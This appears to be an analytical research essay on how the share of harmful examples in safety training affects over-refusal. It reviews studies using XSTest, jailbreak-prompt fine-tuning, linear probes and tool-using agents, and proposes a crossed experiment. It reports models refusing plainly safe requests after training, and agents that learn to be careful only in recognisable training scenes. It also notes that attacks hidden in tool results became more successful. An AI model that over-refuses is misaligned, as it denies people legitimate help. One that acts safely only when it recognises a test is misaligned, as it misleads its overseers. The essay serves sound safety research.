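For a language model, the dangerous states are harmful requests and the cautious action is usually to refuse. Most safety-training experiments were designed to build a better model rather than to test the effect of frequency. We can still ask of each whether raising the share of harmful examples makes the model refuse only borderline requests more often, or plainly safe ones too.

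If the model learns a base rate of harmful requests from training, its responses should change only for requests it can't tell from harmful ones. Refusal can also spill over to any request that the network represents similarly to harmful ones. If training includes no safe requests, nothing stops refusal from spreading further.

XSTest, a common test of borderline requests, has 250 safe prompts containing words or topics that people associate with harm. Like the question about killing a Python process, these prompts contain enough information to show that they are safe, so missing information can't explain a refusal.

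### Studies that varied the mix

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) came closest to varying only how often harmful prompts appeared. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reason before answering, first by imitation and then with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. The rest were split evenly between ordinary requests and ambiguous prompts, which look harmful but are not. Any answer to a harmful prompt earned full reward if a moderation tool scored it as safe. On harmless prompts, more helpful answers earned more reward.

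As the harmful share of the training mix rose, the models resisted more attacks, refused more of the safe XSTest prompts and reasoned more briefly. The mix therefore affects borderline behaviour, but this comparison didn't measure refusals of ordinary requests.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect would last, because training ran for fewer than 200 updates (three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 32). The total number of prompts was fixed, so raising the harmful share from 10% to 90% cut the number of ambiguous prompts from 900 to 100. This gave the model far fewer chances to learn that ambiguous prompts are harmless. The harmful share had little effect on models trained on fixed example answers, whether by supervised tuning or a preference-based method.

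In an early run, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts. The reward soon levelled off, the responses became very short, and the model refused harmless prompts too. Refusing earned full reward on every harmful prompt, and only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged refusals on harmless ones. This run did not meet the coverage condition, so it isn't evidence about frequency. In another comparison, adding ambiguous prompts to the harmless ones reduced refusals without making the model less safe, but this changed the content of the data.

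*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose training proportions shifted by accident. Its developers raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 but left the number of general examples unchanged. General examples fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that kind. Each over-refusal figure is based on only 34 prompts, so one answer changes it by about 3 percentage points.

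Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, studied models that lose some of their safety when a user fine-tunes them on a narrow task. They mixed safety examples into the task data, usually one for every hundred task examples, and varied this ratio when the task was school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more of the safe prompts in XSTest.

At the 100:1 ratio, accuracy on seven plainly safe tasks generally stayed within about 2% of its level without safety data. For example, training Llama-3-8B with random safety examples from the Aegis dataset cut its average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 7.5% and left its mathematics accuracy at 66.2%. But these tasks made up 99% of the training data, so the result is little evidence of how safety data affects plainly safe requests that the training didn't cover.

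A larger share of "safety data" doesn't always increase refusals, either. Random examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, raised the same model's rate of harmful answers to 59%, and increasing their share raised it further. Some of the supposedly safe answers in that dataset comply with the harmful request. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose examples where the recorded answer was a much clearer refusal than the model's own, the rate fell to 13.7% at the same 1% share.

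### Training on harmful requests alone

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured refusals of borderline and plainly safe requests. They gave two Llama models 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which hide a harmful request in, for example, a role-play, and sampled 64 answers to each. They kept the prompts that sometimes succeeded, then trained each model on the hardest half, about 1,200 prompts, paired with the model's own safe answers. In a second version of the training, they alternated the same prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers.

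| Model | Training data | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.5% | 22% | 4.5% |
| 8B | Harmful only | 2.1% | 84% | 32% |
| 8B | Harmful and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49% | 14% |
| 3B | None | 20.1% | 14% | 5.1% |
| 3B | Harmful only | 1.1% | 90% | 55% |
| 3B | Harmful and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66% | 19% |

Refusal rates rose by more percentage points for lookalikes than for plain requests, but the models also refused a third to a half of the plain requests. Training on ordinary harmless requests changed the refusal rate for plain requests by at most about 1 percentage point, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the increase.

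A base-rate effect alone doesn't fit these results well. It would change the models' threshold for refusing but not their sensitivity, d′. If we count every safe answer to a jailbreak as a refusal, training on harmful requests alone lowered d′ between jailbreaks and lookalikes from about 2.0 to 1.0 in the 8B model and from 1.9 to 1.0 in the 3B model. By this rough measure, the models became worse at telling the two apart as well as more cautious. Adding the lookalikes to training raised d′ to about 1.7 in the 8B model and 1.4 in the 3B model.

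The second version kept the harmful examples unchanged and lowered their share from 100% to 50% by adding harmless examples of exactly the kind that the model was refusing. Gupta and colleagues didn't try adding an equal number of ordinary harmless requests instead, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the lower share. The content of the added examples probably mattered a good deal, since trigger-matched data helped much more than general data in Xue and colleagues' experiments.

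López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found an even larger jump in refusals in *Safety for Whom?* They wanted a model that refuses to write political persuasion but still answers factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 persuasion requests paired with refusals, with no harmless examples. After four passes through the data, the model refused 85% of new persuasion requests, up from 9%. It also refused 74% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

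After twelve passes, the model also refused 64% of a set of factual political questions, such as what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy. Most people would call that question plainly safe, though it shares its topic with the persuasion requests. The study didn't report refusals of safe requests on unrelated subjects such as cooking, and the harmful share was again 100%, so this is also a coverage failure.

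### The same share with different content

When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless examples, the content of those examples mattered as much as their number. One version used about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from an outside source. Another kept nearly all the same prompts but replaced the answers with Qwen's own, after checking that they weren't refusals. The proportions barely changed, but XSTest refusals fell from 15% to 5% with one set of refusal data and from 25% to 4% with another. The rate of unsafe answers rose modestly.

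In a further comparison, they added 5,000 benign counterparts of the persuasion requests to a mix that already had 5,000 general harmless examples. This lowered the harmful share from 89% to 80%:

| Model | Benign counterparts | Factual political questions refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 82% | 18.0% |
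| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 29% | 19.2% |

Refusals fell only on questions like the added ones, as the similarity account of spillover predicts. If the harmful share alone were responsible, refusals should have fallen on both tests.

The wording of safe answers to harmful requests also affects how often a model refuses harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both. Models trained only on explanations refused the fewest harmless requests at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

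*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used the most lopsided mix, training tool-using agents on 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign cases, or about 17 harmful cases for every benign one. The sensitive cases are legitimate requests where a mistake could do damage. The reward scores the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness. Helpfulness has zero weight in harmful cases and the most weight in benign ones.

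On four safety tests, Qwen3-8B's average risk score fell from 53% to 16%, while its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell only from 84% to 80%. The share of harmful cases evidently doesn't determine how a model handles plain requests. The reward also matters. With the same cases, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 71% on ordinary tool calls under the detailed reward, but under either of two simpler rewards its output broke down and it scored 0%.

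However, Loye and colleagues neither varied the mix nor tested harmless requests that look risky. In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". Most comparison agents deleted files at once, while the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation. As with the unlabelled folder, whether asking is the better choice depends on how often such files turn out to matter. Repeating the request with proof that every file has a backup would show whether the agent still asks when it doesn't need to.

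### A crossed experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of frequency, partly because the harmful share can't change on its own. With h harmful and s safe examples, the share is h/(h + s), so raising it requires more harmful examples or fewer safe ones. Kim and colleagues fixed the total, the Manacá developers at first fixed the number of general examples, and Gupta and colleagues fixed the number of harmful ones.

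*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples designed to prevent over-refusal. Three of the combinations have equal numbers of each, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the amount of data from that of the ratio. The purpose was to find a good mix, though, and the safety share ranged only from 42% to 70%.

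To tell the routes apart, researchers would have to cross the danger share with three other factors. In the folder task, the factors could be:

- **Danger share:** 0.5% or 20% of training folders.
- **Visibility:** no label, or a truthful one.
- **Model size:** small or large.
- **Training length:** short or long, with backed-up folders that match the only copies in everything except the label.

This gives sixteen combinations. The researchers would test every agent on the same new folders and record C, the percentage of safe folders that it checks. The effect of enrichment is then

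E = C(20% danger) − C(0.5% danger),

with one value of E for each of the eight combinations of the other factors. The routes predict different patterns:

| Route | Reveal the hazard | Use a larger model | Train longer with matched safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | E falls to zero | E stays the same | E stays the same |
| Limited capacity | E remains | E falls towards zero | E levels off above zero |
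| Spillover | E remains at first | Depends on how similar the folders are inside the model | E falls towards zero |
| Harm budget or worst-case objective | E can remain | E can remain | E can remain |

The last row applies only if the developer trains with one of those objectives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enrichment raises the checking of safe folders by 95 points without labels and by 40 points with them. Revealing the hazard through labels then removes 55 points of the effect. If longer training reduces the remaining 40 points to 15, and a larger model removes the rest, then spillover accounts for about 25 of the 40 points and limited capacity for about 15.

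Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Dong and colleagues always hid the hazard until the agent checked, so their experiments belong to the unlabelled half. Gupta and colleagues compared two model sizes, and the smaller model refused more lookalikes after training, with or without the harmless examples. That fits the capacity route, but the smaller model may just have needed more training, which is also possible in Reflection AI's comparison of two sizes.

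The results of López-Ávila and colleagues match the last column's prediction for spillover. Without harmless examples, extra training did little to reduce XSTest refusals, which were 74% after four passes and 70% after twelve. In another set of runs, refusals of factual political questions rose to 49% during training when the data lacked benign counterparts, and fell to between 3% and 8% when it included them.

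The researchers should also reach the 20% share by repeating the dangerous folders already in the 0.5% mix, because new ones would give the enriched agents more information as well as more practice. They should record how many dangerous folders each agent deletes, since an agent that deletes everything would also have a perfect score on safe folders.

### Probing what the model distinguishes

When a model responds to two requests in the same way, a *linear probe* can help show whether it distinguishes them internally, which behaviour alone can't show. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts, for example, whether a request is harmful.

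Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of the models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of those versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The probes read the model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's answer. At the end of the request, they separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless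 ones, most of all for the requests that the model went on to answer.

So a model can hold a distinction that doesn't govern its action. In the folder experiment, a probe could test whether the activations distinguish only copies from backed-up folders after the agent has read the file list:

- If the danger is hidden, no probe should beat chance, whatever the size of the model.
- If capacity is the problem, a probe may fail on the small model and succeed on the large one.
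- If spillover is the problem, a probe may succeed even though the agent checks both kinds of folder.

The second and third cases can overlap. A small model might represent the label early on but lack the capacity to turn it into the right action, so a successful probe doesn't rule out a capacity limit. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They studied supervised fine-tuning that weakened refusal, so applying their method to reinforcement learning on an enriched mix is an extrapolation.

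One of their results bears directly on over-refusal. In the original models, the probe just before the answer flagged 47–83% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1–6%. Most of this difference comes from where the probes' thresholds lie, so it does not show that the models recognise these requests as harmless and refuse them anyway. The probe at the end of the request also flagged fewer harmful requests from new sources, 27–51% against 97–99%. Taking the middle of each range, d′ is about 1.5 at the end of the request and 1.7 just before the answer, so the two probes separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well.

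### Training scenes that look artificial

Developers often have to invent the dangerous situations they add to training. For RUBAS, GPT-5.1 wrote the user requests and simulated environments, using a library of 805 tools. It was instructed to avoid artificial names like "TestCorp123" and to write short tasks of one to three actions. Loye and colleagues acknowledge that such scenarios may not fully reflect what deployed agents encounter.

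If an agent can recognise the invented scenes, it may learn to be careful only in those. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 unlabelled folders from real use, 5 of them dangerous, and adds 244 invented dangerous ones to bring the danger share to 20%. If every invented folder has a recognisable style, the agent can treat that style as a label and learn to check the folders that have it. Only 0.5% of the rest are dangerous, so it deletes them without checking, as before. It would do very well on tests from the same generator and still lose five folders per thousand in real use.

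This could make the results of the crossed experiment misleading. Enrichment would have no effect on real folders, just as if the agent could see the danger, but it would have a large effect on invented folders.

Adding invented *safe* folders only partly solves the problem. If the folders have truthful labels, the invented style no longer reveals whether a folder is dangerous, so the agent has to read the label, and it may then do the same with real folders. Without labels, the style still indicates how common danger is. With 244 safe and 244 dangerous invented folders, half the folders in that style are dangerous, so the agent should check them and keep deleting the real ones.

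Some evidence suggests that a model's learned caution depends on how closely a request resembles its training data. López-Ávila and colleagues trained one model on persuasion requests of deliberately varied length, including very short ones, and another on requests whose length was left to the generator. The second model refused fewer persuasion requests in every length group. The gap was largest for requests of two to eight words and narrowed above fifteen words, where the second model's training data had better coverage. The two datasets differed in other ways too, so length may not be the whole explanation.

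The comparison agents in the RUBAS study show a similar weakness. After Qwen3-8B learned to imitate safe behaviour recorded from another model, its harm score on openly malicious requests fell from 53% to 8%, but the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results rose from 5.5% to 22%.

Researchers could test for this problem by making real versus invented tasks another factor in the crossed design. They could recreate recorded real tasks in a sandbox, add invented ones, and plant the same hazard in some tasks of each kind. If enrichment made the agent more careful only in the invented tasks, the agent would have learned to recognise the training scenes.
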